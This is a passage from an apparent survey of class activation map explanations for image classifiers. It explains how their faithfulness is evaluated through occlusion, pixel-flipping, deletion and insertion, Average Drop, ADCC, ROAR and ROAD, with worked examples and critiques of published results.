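The distinction also affects the finished map, because LIFT-CAM multiplies each feature map by its total contribution. In the earlier whisker and collar example, the Shapley values are 2 and −0.5, which add up to the score of 1.5. LIFT-CAM's heat map has 8 at the top left and −1 at the bottom right, while CAM's has 8 and −2. Like Ablation-CAM, LIFT-CAM counts strong feature maps twice. The Shapley axioms hold for its channel weights but not for the cells of its heat map, and using a single weight per feature map still allows the averaging fault.

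**ShapleyCAM** treats the cells as the players. Each player consists of the values of all the feature maps at one position, so ResNet-50 has 49 players with 2,048 values each. Cai uses the class score plus the logarithm of the class probability as the payoff. The method estimates the payoff for each combination of cells from derivatives at the full image, without testing the combinations.

If the estimate uses only gradients, a cell's effect does not depend on which other cells are present. Its Shapley value is then its gradient multiplied by its value, summed over the feature maps, which is HiResCAM's formula. Cai argues that Grad-CAM's averaging preserves more of the feature maps' content when gradients are noisy, but acknowledges that it may lose the Shapley property.

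ShapleyCAM also uses second derivatives, which capture interactions between cells. Suppose the payoff is a whisker value of 2 in one cell multiplied by an ear value of 3 in another, which gives 6. The gradients are 3 and 2, so multiplying each gradient by its cell's value gives 6 for each cell and a total of 12, twice the payoff. The second derivatives subtract 3 from each cell, leaving the correct Shapley value of 3 for each. The standard version of ShapleyCAM then averages its weights over each feature map, as Grad-CAM does, while the ShapleyCAM-H variant keeps a separate weight for each cell.

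In a ReLU network, any correction has to come from the logarithm of the probability, because the class score's own second derivatives are almost always zero. ShapleyCAM also cannot recover a saturated feature, because the feature's gradient and second derivatives are both zero. The correction made almost no difference on ResNet-50, where the Average Drop was 13.85% for ShapleyCAM and 13.84% for Grad-CAM.

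### From cells to pixels

HiResCAM provably divides the class score exactly among the cells of the last convolutional layer, but the theorem does not cover the layers that turned the pixels into those cells. Those layers can shift values away from the part of the image they came from. For example, a 3 × 3 filter with a 1 in the middle of its right column and zeros elsewhere copies every value one cell to the left, which is a shift of 32 pixels on ResNet-50's last grid.

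If a network had a few such filters in a row, followed by a head with one fully connected layer, whiskers on the right of the photograph could activate a cell on the left. HiResCAM would calculate the cell's contribution correctly, but the enlarged map would show it over the sofa. Training is unlikely to produce such a uniform shift. Central pixels usually dominate a cell's receptive field, but this doesn't guarantee that a particular map highlights the pixels that activated its cells.

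Applying HiResCAM directly to the pixels does not solve the problem. This turns it into an older method that multiplies each pixel by its gradient, and Draelos and Carin note that the resulting pictures are too noisy to distinguish between classes. The sums also become less informative, because the remainder that Fu and colleagues measured is large in early layers, where much of the score does not belong to any location.

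## Ablation tests on a trained classifier

The proofs in the previous section apply only to the cells of the last convolutional layer, but users see a heat map laid over pixels. Most papers on new methods therefore test the finished map by experiment. If a map marks the pixels that led to "tabby cat", erasing those pixels should lower the probability of that label, and erasing the dark parts of the map should change it much less. This ablation test needs only the trained classifier and some photographs, which nobody has to annotate by hand.

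### Covering one patch at a time

The idea goes back to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), which tested whether a classifier locates the object or relies on its surroundings. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. The resulting occlusion map comes entirely from the classifier's outputs. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the classifier's top guess became "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible.

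A second photograph showed a car with text on it. The feature map with the strongest response highlighted the text, but the class probability depended most on the wheel. A strong response is therefore an unreliable sign of importance, which is a problem for methods such as Eigen-CAM that display the strongest pattern in the target layer.

Grad-CAM's developers used occlusion maps as a reference for their own method. On 2,510 photographs of everyday scenes from PASCAL VOC 2007, they measured the rank correlation between occlusion maps and the maps from four methods. Rank correlation is 1 if two maps put the patches in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. It was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. The developers concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than the alternatives, but a correlation of about 0.25 is weak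 agreement.

Some of the disagreement may come from a limitation of the occlusion map used as the reference. Occlusion tests one patch at a time, so, like Ablation-CAM, it misses redundant evidence such as the whiskers and ears in the earlier example.

### Pixel-flipping

Removing regions one after another, without putting them back, avoids this problem because both the whiskers and the ears eventually disappear. The procedure is called pixel-flipping, after an early version for black-and-white images that switched each pixel to the opposite value. Samek, Binder and colleagues extended it to colour photographs in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015).

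They divided each photograph into regions of 9 × 9 pixels and ranked the regions by their values in the heat map. Starting with the highest, they replaced each region with random pixel values and reran the classifier after every replacement. They stopped after 100 regions, or 15.7% of the picture, and repeated the process 10 times to even out the effect of the random values. If *f₀* is the classifier's output for the original photograph and *fₖ* is the output after *k* replacements, the score for one photograph is the average fall over all *L* steps:

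AOPC = [ (f₀ − f₀) + (f₀ − f₁) + … + (f₀ − f_L) ] / (L + 1)

AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve", and a higher value is better.

Samek and colleagues tested three methods on 5,040 photographs from each of three datasets. All three methods trace the output back to the pixels, but none is a class activation map. As a control, they also removed regions in random order. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output among the neurons of each earlier layer in turn, scored best on all three datasets. Maps based on plain gradients did worse than the random order on SUN397, a dataset of scene photographs.

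The same gradient maps beat the random order, at least at first, on photographs from MIT Places, the dataset used to train that classifier. Samek and colleagues suggest that gradients are less reliable on pictures unlike the training data. They also found that the methods beat random removal by less on scenes than on photographs of objects, because a cluttered scene contains evidence almost everywhere. An ablation score therefore depends on the classifier, the photographs and the heat map.

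A single score can also hide the shape of the curve. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) applied pixel-flipping to VGG-16 and ResNet-50 and found that with integrated gradients, the output initially fell by far the fastest, then levelled off. A method with this kind of curve could rank first or last, depending on how many pixels the researchers removed.

### Deletion and insertion

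In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced a heat map method of the same name. It runs the classifier on thousands of randomly masked copies of a photograph and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the class probability high. To compare RISE with other methods, they proposed two tests, which are now the most common versions of the ablation test.

The deletion test works as follows:

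1. Run the classifier on the full photograph and record the class probability.
2. Set the pixels with the highest values in the heat map to a constant, such as black.
3. Record the new probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the next group of pixels until none are left.
5. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed and compute the area under the curve.

A low area is good, because it means that the probability fell quickly. The insertion test runs in the opposite direction:

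1. Blur the photograph heavily and record the class probability.
2. Restore the original pixels where the heat map is highest.
3. Record the new probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the photograph is complete.
5. Compute the area under the curve, where a high value is good.

For example, suppose two heat maps, A and B, rank the same four equal regions of a photograph in different orders. The deletion test gives these probabilities:

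| Regions removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Map B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

With straight lines between the points, the area is the sum of half the first value, the three middle values and half the last value, divided by four. This gives (0.45 + 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.025) / 4 ≈ 0.29 for map A and about 0.53 for map B, so map A does better. The AOPC for the same numbers is 0.57 for map A and 0.38 for map B. A higher AOPC is better, so the ranking is the same.

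Both curves start with the full photograph and end with a blank one, so their endpoints are the same. They differ because the regions are removed in a different order, and nearly half of the difference comes from the gap after the first region. According to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023), researchers usually continue until every pixel has changed, but some stop after 3.6%, 30% or 50% of pixels. If the example stopped after one region, the average heights of the curves would be 0.65 and about 0.88. Scores from studies with different stopping points are therefore not comparable.

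Petsiuk and colleagues used a blurred image as the background for insertion and a plain fill for deletion. In insertion, adding pixels to a plain background creates sharp edges that can mislead the classifier. An oval patch on a blank canvas, for example, might look like a balloon. Starting from a blurred image reduces this problem and gave every method a higher score. In deletion, blurring a small region removes too little, because a good classifier can fill in the missing detail from the surroundings. With either fill, most of the pictures in these tests are unlike anything in the training data, a problem the next section discusses.

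The two tests also favour different maps. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) points out that deletion starts from the real photograph, so destroying one small, crucial area can be enough to lower the class score. Insertion starts far from the photograph, so a more spread-out map does better because it adds useful secondary information sooner. When the researchers changed the grid size of their own method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, finer maps did better on deletion and coarser ones did better on insertion. The researchers prefer deletion because it stays closer to the original image.

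On ImageNet's validation set, Petsiuk and colleagues found that RISE beat Grad-CAM on both tests. With ResNet-50, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion, against 0.123 for Grad-CAM, and 0.727 on insertion, against 0.677. RISE has the same advantage as Score-CAM because it builds its maps by masking the photograph and measuring the class probability, much as the tests do.

### Average Drop and Increase in Confidence

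Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2018), in *Grad-CAM++*, proposed a quicker test with a single masked picture. They multiplied each photograph by its heat map, pixel by pixel, so that areas with a value of 1 stayed as they were and areas with a value of 0 turned black. If *Y* is the class output for the full photograph and *O* is the output for the masked one, the drop for that photograph is:

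drop = max(0, Y − O) / Y × 100%

Average Drop is the mean drop over all photographs, and lower is better. Increase in Confidence, which many papers call Average Increase, is the percentage of photographs where *O* is higher than *Y*.

Suppose masking lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.72 on one photograph and raises it from 0.50 to 0.60 on another. The drop is 0.18 / 0.90 = 20% for the first photograph. It is zero for the second, because the formula counts a gain as a drop of zero. The Average Drop is therefore 10%, and the Increase in Confidence is 50% because the probability rose on one of the two photographs.

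Average Drop divides by the output for the full photograph, which puts confident and unconfident predictions on the same scale. Deletion does not correct for confidence. If map A's probabilities were all half as large, starting at 0.45 instead of 0.90, its area would also halve, to about 0.15, even though the map ranked the regions no better. Some later papers print a different denominator for Average Drop, so comparing numbers across papers requires checking the formula.

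On the ImageNet validation set with VGG-16, Grad-CAM++ had an Average Drop of 36.8%, against 46.6% for Grad-CAM, and an Increase in Confidence of 17.1%, against 13.4%. It also had the smaller drop on 70.7% of photographs. On PASCAL VOC 2007, Grad-CAM++ had the lower Average Drop (19.5% against 28.5%), but Grad-CAM had the higher Increase in Confidence (21.4% against 19.0%). Chattopadhyay and colleagues nevertheless present the VOC results as further support for Grad-CAM++. They give no measure of spread for these figures.

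Average Drop depends on the values in a heat map, whereas deletion and insertion depend only on the order of the pixels. Suppose a map gives a cat's face 1, its body 0.25 and the background 0.04. Taking the square root of every value changes these to 1, 0.5 and 0.2. The order is the same, so the deletion and insertion scores don't change. But Average Drop is measured on the photograph multiplied by the map. A body pixel with a brightness of 200 fades to 50 with the original map, but only to 100 with the square-root map. The classifier receives a picture closer to the original, so Average Drop will probably improve, although the new map contains no new information about what the classifier used.

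### A map of ones

A heat map can get a perfect Average Drop without explaining anything about the classifier's decision. A map with a value of 1 everywhere leaves the photograph unchanged, so its Average Drop is 0%.

Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, turned the objection into an experiment. Their Fake-CAM, the useless map mentioned earlier, is 1 everywhere except for a single zero in the top left corner. They tested it on all 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set with six classifiers. These are their results for ResNet-50, including their measure of complexity, which is in effect the average value of the map:

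| Method | Average Drop | Increase in Confidence | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 33.0% | 24.3% | 22.2% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 12.8% | 40.6% | 44.0% |
| Score-CAM | 8.6% | 46.0% | 42.1% |
| Fake-CAM | 0.4% | 47.5% | 100.0% |

Fake-CAM scores best on both of the older measures. Its high Increase in Confidence makes sense because the measure counts any rise, however small. Changing one corner of a photograph shifts the probability slightly, and nearly half of these shifts are upward.

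Among the real methods, Grad-CAM has by far the darkest maps and the largest drop, which fits the idea that brighter maps do better. But brightness can't be the whole explanation, because on VGG-16 Score-CAM had a smaller drop than Grad-CAM++ (26.1% compared with 32.9%) even though its maps had a lower average value (20.3% compared with 26.3%).

As a remedy, Poppi and colleagues proposed a combined score called ADCC, which has three parts:

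- **Coherency** measures whether the map stays the same when the method runs again on the masked photograph. It is the correlation between the two maps, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
- **Complexity** penalises maps that highlight too much of the picture.
- **Drop** is the Average Drop defined above, written as a fraction.

ADCC is the harmonic mean of coherency, 1 − complexity and 1 − drop:

ADCC = 3 / [ 1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/(1 − drop) ]

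Grad-CAM's coherency on ResNet-50 was 0.828, so its ADCC is 3 / (1/0.828 + 1/0.778 + 1/0.670) ≈ 0.75. ADCC is a harmonic mean, so it is close to zero if any of its parts is. Fake-CAM has a complexity of 1, so its ADCC is practically zero despite its near-perfect drop.

ADCC also narrows the differences between the real methods. On ResNet-50, Average Drop ranged from 8.6% to 33.0%, but ADCC ranged only from 75.3 for Grad-CAM to 78.1 for Score-CAM, out of 100. ADCC can change the methods' ranking too. Grad-CAM had the worst Average Drop on both ResNeXt classifiers but the best ADCC, because its maps were more compact.

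It is less clear whether this makes ADCC a better measure of faithfulness. Compactness is reasonable to want in an explanation, and Samek and colleagues had already used the file size of compressed heat maps as a secondary quality measure. But if a classifier recognises a kitchen from the whole room, a faithful map has to be broad, and ADCC penalises breadth. Coherency doesn't guarantee faithfulness either, since a map that never changes gets a perfect coherency score, as Fake-CAM did. Nothing in the classifier justifies weighting the three parts equally. Later researchers have also found trivial maps that score well on ADCC.

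The score is still used. Couairon and colleagues reported it in 2025 alongside its separate parts, and Eshghi and colleagues list it among the measures in recent comparisons. Readers can use the separate parts to check whether a method with a low drop also has unusually bright maps.

### ADAPT-CAM: level on two tests, far ahead on another

A method from 2026 shows why that information matters. Sahar, Madni and colleagues (2026), in *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, introduced ADAPT-CAM, which sets most of its parameters separately for each image. For each feature map, it adds up the squared gradients of the class probability to get a total *E*. It then computes a quantity *Q* that measures how quickly the gradients change, giving more weight to strongly active cells. Together these produce a reliability factor:

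α ≈ [ E / (E + λQ) ]ᵖ

The factor is close to 1 when the gradients are steady. It is smaller when they change quickly, which makes them less reliable for predicting the effect of a large change. The method estimates λ and *p* from the image.

Next, ADAPT-CAM multiplies this factor by each cell's positive gradient and by the cell's contrast with its neighbours, then adds up the results over the feature map. It ranks the feature maps by these totals and shrinks the weights of the lower-ranked ones. The final heat map is a weighted sum of the original feature maps, with one non-negative weight per map, and is lightly smoothed.

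Sahar and colleagues tested the method on 500 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs. The table compares ADAPT-CAM with the best of six other methods on each measure. The figures after ± are standard errors, which indicate how much an average would typically vary between random samples of the same size.

| Classifier and measure | ADAPT-CAM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, insertion | 0.582 ± 0.012 | 0.578 ± 0.012 (Grad-CAM++) |
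| DenseNet-121, deletion | 0.089 ± 0.005 | 0.092 ± 0.005 (Eigen-CAM) |
| DenseNet-121, Average Drop | 16.8% ± 1.1 | 38.9% ± 1.8 (Grad-CAM++) |
| ResNet-50, insertion | 0.530 ± 0.012 | 0.523 ± 0.013 (Score-CAM) |
| ResNet-50, deletion | 0.084 ± 0.004 | 0.088 ± 0.005 (Eigen-CAM) |
| ResNet-50, Average Drop | 19.1% ± 1.1 | 41.2% ± 1.7 (Grad-CAM++) |

ADAPT-CAM scores nearly the same as the closest competing methods on insertion and deletion. Its Average Drop is less than half that of the best competing method, and this difference is far too large to be due to chance.

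These results could arise if ADAPT-CAM ranks pixels about as well as the other methods but gives more of them high values, as in the square-root example. Sahar and colleagues describe their example maps as compact, which counts against this explanation, but they do not report complexity or any other measure of brightness. Alternatively, the values may really be better, for example because they keep secondary evidence visible that other methods make too dark. To decide between the two explanations, one could replace the values in every map with their ranks before masking, so that all the maps were equally bright. If ADAPT-CAM kept its lead, brightness could not be the reason.

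ADAPT-CAM's lead may also reflect how the other methods were run. Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM should give identical maps at the end of ResNet-50, but in this comparison their Average Drops were 54.1% and 64.9%. Cai's results showed that such a gap can appear when software reads the feature maps before the final ReLU, which also makes both methods do worse. ADAPT-CAM's 19.1% would not stand out among Poppi and colleagues' results for the same type of classifier, where Grad-CAM++ had 12.8% and Score-CAM 8.6%. However, the two studies' procedures may differ in other ways.

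The pattern was different on vision transformers. With ViT-B/16, ADAPT-CAM scored about the same as RISE on Average Drop (19.2% against 20.2%) but much better on deletion (0.352 against 0.484). Brighter maps could not produce that difference, because the deletion score doesn't depend on brightness. With the same classifier on photographs of flowers, however, RISE had the better deletion score (0.364 against 0.393).

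### Random controls

A deletion score of 0.09 means little unless it is compared with the score of a random heat map. Removing pixels in any order damages a photograph, so the class probability falls even if the map is random.

*Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) includes a random map in its insertion test on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The random map scored 0.233, 0.166, 0.115 and 0.138 on four classifiers. Occlusion scored 0.154, 0.115, 0.152 and 0.135, worse than the random map on three of the four. Without the random map for comparison, a reader might have taken occlusion for a weak but working method. The result also casts doubt on occlusion maps as a reference for Grad-CAM, although the test is not a fair trial of occlusion, because it starts from an almost empty picture and occlusion works by covering one small patch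 of a full picture.

Fake-CAM can also serve as a rough control, because almost all its values are equal and the order of its pixels is therefore arbitrary. On VGG-16, it had an insertion score of 35.7 out of 100, above Grad-CAM's 19.6 and XGrad-CAM's 15.0. On the other five classifiers, every real method scored higher than Fake-CAM on insertion. Fake-CAM had the worst deletion score on all six classifiers.

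The result can depend on the images as well as the classifier. *endoExplain* (2026) audited classifiers for colonoscopy images and found that, among images with high scores, random deletion lowered the output more than deletion guided by any of the class activation maps.

A random map is a weak baseline because it doesn't locate the main object. Eigen-CAM, which ignores the class, is a stronger one. In the tests by Sahar and colleagues, it had the second-best deletion score on both convolutional classifiers, slightly ahead of Grad-CAM. Erasing the main object destroys the evidence for its class, whether or not the map depends on that class. A good deletion score therefore shows that a map highlights something the output depends on, but not that it explains why the classifier chose the class.

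The classifier's response to a blank picture also affects deletion scores. On one set of photographs of diseased apple leaves, Dekdegue and colleagues found deletion scores between 71 and 78 out of 100 for all seven methods they compared, so the probability of the true class must have stayed high through most of the removal. The classifier had only a few classes to choose from and may have given the true class a high probability even when the image was mostly black. A random control would show how much room such a test leaves for any method to do well.

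### How large a difference has to be

Scores vary greatly from one photograph to the next. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), RISE had an average insertion score of 0.50 on ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 0.26 between photographs. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of photographs, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction. For a standard deviation of 0.26, this gives:

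| Photographs | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.026 | ± 0.051 |
| 500 | 0.012 | ± 0.023 |
| 2,000 | 0.006 | ± 0.011 |
| 50,000 | 0.001 | ± 0.002 |

The figures for 500 photographs agree well with the standard errors for ADAPT-CAM. ADAPT-CAM scores 0.004 higher than Grad-CAM++ on insertion, which is a third of a standard error.

These intervals are often too wide for comparing two methods, because both methods are usually tested on the same photographs. If one method scored 0.01 higher than another on every photograph, its lead would be certain, however much the scores varied between photographs. The standard error should therefore be calculated from the difference between the two methods' scores on each photograph. Most papers don't publish the numbers needed for this.

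Dekdegue and colleagues rank methods by insertion minus deletion, and Fusion-CAM comes first on all six of their datasets. On ImageNet, it scored 47.86 and Group-CAM scored 47.62. With 2,000 photographs, the standard error of the insertion part alone would be about 0.6, more than twice the gap, if the standard deviation were similar. They don't report the spread of the scores, so readers can't tell whether Fusion-CAM would still lead on a new sample. Fusion-CAM had a larger lead on Average Drop, with 13.3% against 16.3% for the next-best method, but Group-CAM had the better deletion score.

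The ± sign can also give the variation between runs on the same photographs. Petsiuk and colleagues report RISE's insertion score on ResNet-50 as 0.7267 ± 0.0006, where 0.0006 is the variation between three runs with different random masks. The choice of masks therefore made little difference to the score, but the ± figure doesn't measure how the score would change with other photographs.

For every photograph, Omae and Takahashi computed insertion and deletion scores for their heat map and, as a control, for a random order of pixels. They compared the pairs with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether the differences tend to go in one direction without assuming that they follow a bell curve. They warn that some significant results could be due to chance because they ran the test many times. In 20 comparisons with no real effect, a 5% threshold would produce one false positive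 on average.

Confidence intervals only cover the luck of the sample, and other differences between studies can be much larger. These are published scores for Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 with ImageNet photographs:

| Study | Photographs | Deletion | Insertion | Average Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petsiuk and colleagues | validation set | 0.123 | 0.677 | – |
| Poppi and colleagues | 50,000 | 0.175 | 0.485 | 33.0% |
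| Dekdegue and colleagues | 2,000 | 0.182 | 0.612 | 26.3% |
| Sahar and colleagues | 500 | 0.093 | 0.508 | 54.1% |

Two studies from earlier sections found even lower Average Drops of 12.2% and 13.8%. Sampling can't explain a range from 12% to 54%. The fill, the target layer, the rescaling of the map and the classifier's trained weights could all contribute.

Scores can shift even within a single paper. Sahar and colleagues ran ADAPT-CAM on DenseNet-121 again, with 250 ImageNet photographs, to measure the effect of changing its components one at a time. The full method's Average Drop fell from 16.8% to 10.9% and its insertion score rose from 0.582 to 0.674, but its deletion score worsened from 0.089 to 0.106. For two independent samples of these sizes, the gap in Average Drop is about three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The classifier may have been more confident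 on the 250 photographs, which would tend to raise both the insertion and deletion scores.

Increase in Confidence, measured on 500 photographs, can only be a multiple of 0.2%, but the results for ResNet-50 include 7.85% and 12.75%. Those figures must come from a different number of photographs or from an average over several runs, and the paper mentions neither.

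## Ablation tests that allow for unnatural images

A photograph with half its pixels blacked out is unlike the images a classifier was trained on. If the probability of "tabby cat" falls, the hidden pixels may have contained evidence for a cat, or the black areas themselves may have lowered the probability. Deletion, insertion and similar tests cannot distinguish between these two causes, a limitation researchers call the out-of-distribution problem.

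Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the second effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the mean colour. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs classified 76.7% of the clean test pictures correctly but only 0.5% of the damaged ones. New networks trained on equally damaged photographs classified 63.5% of the damaged test pictures correctly. Most of the information was therefore still in the pictures, and the first network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such damage.

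### Holes that resemble objects

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) tested how removing patches of an image changes a classifier's prediction. They blacked out 16 × 16 pixel patches of a photograph that ResNet-50 had recognised as a flatworm. Depending on which patches they removed, the prediction changed to "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling". When they removed a random half of every ImageNet photograph, the predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as "maze" and "carton". Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias.

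The bias can make an ablation test uninformative. In one experiment, researchers took explanations from LIME, an older method that scores regions by switching them on and off, and blacked out the top-ranked regions for ResNet-50. The predictions changed at about the same rate whether the explanations came from that network, a second ResNet-50, a vision transformer or a random generator. The test therefore could not distinguish the network's own explanations from random ones, though this may be partly because LIME itself blacks out regions.

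Vision transformers can avoid the problem because software can leave out a patch's token instead of painting over the patch. When patches were removed this way, removing those chosen by the transformer's own LIME explanations changed its predictions fastest, while removing those chosen by random explanations had little effect. Convolutional networks need a complete grid of pixels, so the removed regions must always be filled with something.

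### The fill can decide which method wins

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (*Back to the Baseline*, 2025) ran the deletion test on ResNet-50 with more than 15 explanation methods and 11 fills, including black, mean colours, several kinds of noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed greatly with the fill. The insertion ranking was much steadier, but on average about 80% of the insertion score came from pictures unlike the training data. Picard and colleagues suggest that insertion rewards maps that make the picture recognisable in as few steps as possible, whatever the fill. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, as Dekdegue and colleagues do, did not remove the dependence on the fill.

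Unnatural images don't account for all of this dependence. Suppose a class score is the first pixel's value plus three times the second's, and the values are 10 and 2. Blacking out the first pixel lowers the score by 10 and blacking out the second lowers it by 6, so the best map ranks the first pixel higher. If the fill instead darkens a pixel by 1, the score falls by 1 for the first pixel and 3 for the second, so the best map ranks the second pixel higher. Each ranking is correct for the change its fill makes.

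Picard and colleagues give a general proof for linear models that gradient times value is among the best maps for deletion with a black fill, and that the plain gradient is among the best with a fill that adds random noise. The second part of the proof has a sign error. Noise between 0 and 1 brightens pixels, which raises the score wherever the weight is positive. The result holds if the noise darkens pixels instead.

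A good fill should remove the evidence and leave a picture that the network can process normally. Among the standard fills that Picard and colleagues tried, those that removed more information also pushed the pictures further from the training data. Most of the fills were not neutral either, since a ResNet-50 confidently predicted a class for most images that consisted only of fill. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) found that a subtler fill, which paints each region in its own mean colour, hid less from the classifier than using one colour for all regions, especially when the regions were small.

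### ROAR: removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues' solution was to train the network on damaged pictures. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), works as follows:

1. Compute a heat map for every picture in the training and test sets.
2. In each picture, replace the highest-ranked pixels, for example the top 30%, with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training set.
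4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test set, where a lower value means a better heat map.
5. Repeat with other shares of pixels, and train five networks for each.

The idea was first tested on artificial data with 16 inputs, of which only four carried information, and a ranking that wrongly put those four last. As inputs were removed in ranked order, accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed level until 75% of the inputs were gone and only the four informative ones were left.

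These are the results for ImageNet with 90% of the pixels removed:

| Ranking of the pixels | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.5% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% |
| Gradients | 66.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1% |
| VarGrad | 10.4% |

Three well-known methods did worse than random removal, and two others did far better. Those two compute gradients for 15 noisy copies of the picture, then one averages the squared gradients and the other takes their variance.

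Hooker and colleagues did not test any class activation maps, but later papers ran ROAR on Grad-CAM using CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures in ten classes. In *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), Grad-CAM and two of the paper's own methods clearly beat the rest. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), Grad-CAM did slightly better than the paper's own method. The researchers suspected that this was because Grad-CAM's maps are smooth, and the gap closed when they smoothed their own maps.

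### Why smooth maps do well

Song, Cha and Seo studied this effect directly in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, a 2023 preprint that reached a workshop in 2026. They used photographs of 200 bird species to compare randomly removing scattered pixels with randomly removing a single rectangle of the same total area.

| Share removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
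| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

The figures are accuracies after retraining. The rectangle contains no information about the classifier, yet by ROAR's standard it is an excellent explanation. Removing scattered pixels lowers accuracy only a little because the surrounding pixels have nearly the same values, whereas a rectangle can cover the whole bird. Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two best methods removed whole objects while the others removed pixels spread over the picture, so some of the two methods' large lead may come from the shape of the removed area.

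Song and colleagues then blurred the heat maps of several methods. Blurring cannot add information about the classifier, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. The results for Grad-CAM were inconclusive, probably because its maps are already so coarse that a little blurring hardly changes them. Grad-CAM's ROAR scores may therefore already benefit from this smoothness. Scattered random pixels are too easy for class activation maps to beat, and a random blob of similar size and smoothness would be a fairer control.

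Without retraining, removing scattered pixels can hurt a classifier's performance more than removing a single block. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) attributes part of the score drop in pixel-flipping to the isolated pixels that scattered removal leaves behind. A random control can therefore look too strong in an ordinary deletion test and too weak in ROAR.

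### A different network

ROAR measures the accuracy of retrained networks, which did not produce the heat maps. This can make its scores misleading, as a simplified version of an example from Song and colleagues shows. Suppose each picture has two pixels, and the left one determines the class while the right one is irrelevant. A badly trained classifier uses the right pixel, so a faithful map marks that pixel. Removing it does not lower the retrained network's accuracy, so the map gets a poor score. A map that always marks the left pixel gets the best possible score, even though it does not depend on the classifier.

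Hooker and colleagues reply that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative for the original network too. This inference is reasonable for an accurate network of the same design, but less so for one that relies on a shortcut, the case where a faithful map would be most useful. Also, if whiskers and ears are redundant, the retrained network can learn to use whichever remains, so accuracy falls only after both are removed.

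The procedure also requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets, including some for a reverse test that keeps the top-ranked pixels. They trained five networks on each dataset, for a total of 2,700 training runs.

### How the removed area reveals the class

Retraining creates another problem, because the new network can learn from the holes. Suppose the task is to classify whether an object is on the left or the right. A good heat map marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a hole on the same side. The retrained network can use the hole's position to answer correctly, so its accuracy stays high and ROAR gives the good map a bad score.

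Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured how much class information the masks leak on CIFAR-10. They trained a network on the masks alone, which showed only where pixels had been removed. With masks from one method, a smoothed version of integrated gradients, the network predicted the right class almost 80% of the time, compared with about 85% for a network that saw the full pictures.

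They describe the leak with information theory. The information about the class in an altered picture equals

(information in the remaining pixels, given the mask) + (information in the mask) − (information the mask would add to the altered picture)

If every removed pixel has the same colour, anyone can recover the mask from the picture. Knowing the mask then adds no information, so the last term is zero and the mask's information is not reduced. If the fill hides the mask, the last term grows and cancels most of the second term.

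The leak also explains why tests can contradict each other. It raises accuracy whether the test removes the most or the least relevant pixels first. This makes a map score worse when the most relevant pixels are removed first, because accuracy should then fall quickly, and better when the least relevant are. With a constant fill, smoothed integrated gradients ranked last of four related methods when the most relevant pixels were removed first, and top when the least relevant were.

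### ROAD: filling pixels from their neighbours

Rong and colleagues hide the mask by estimating each removed pixel as a weighted average of its eight neighbours. Each direct neighbour has a weight of 1/6 and each diagonal one 1/12. If a neighbour is missing too, its value is another unknown, and the software solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network cannot detect the filled pixels by their exact averages.

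For example, if a vertical edge has values of 60 on the left and 120 on the right, removing two adjacent pixels, *x* just left of the edge and *y* just right of it, gives the equations *x* = 60 + *y*/6 and *y* = 90 + *x*/6. The solution is *x* ≈ 77 and *y* ≈ 103. The edge is softer but still there, and the hole is hard to spot.

The next table shows accuracies on CIFAR-10 after removing the most relevant pixels according to smoothed integrated gradients.

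| Share removed | Constant fill, retrained | Constant fill, not retrained | Neighbour fill, retrained | Neighbour fill, not retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
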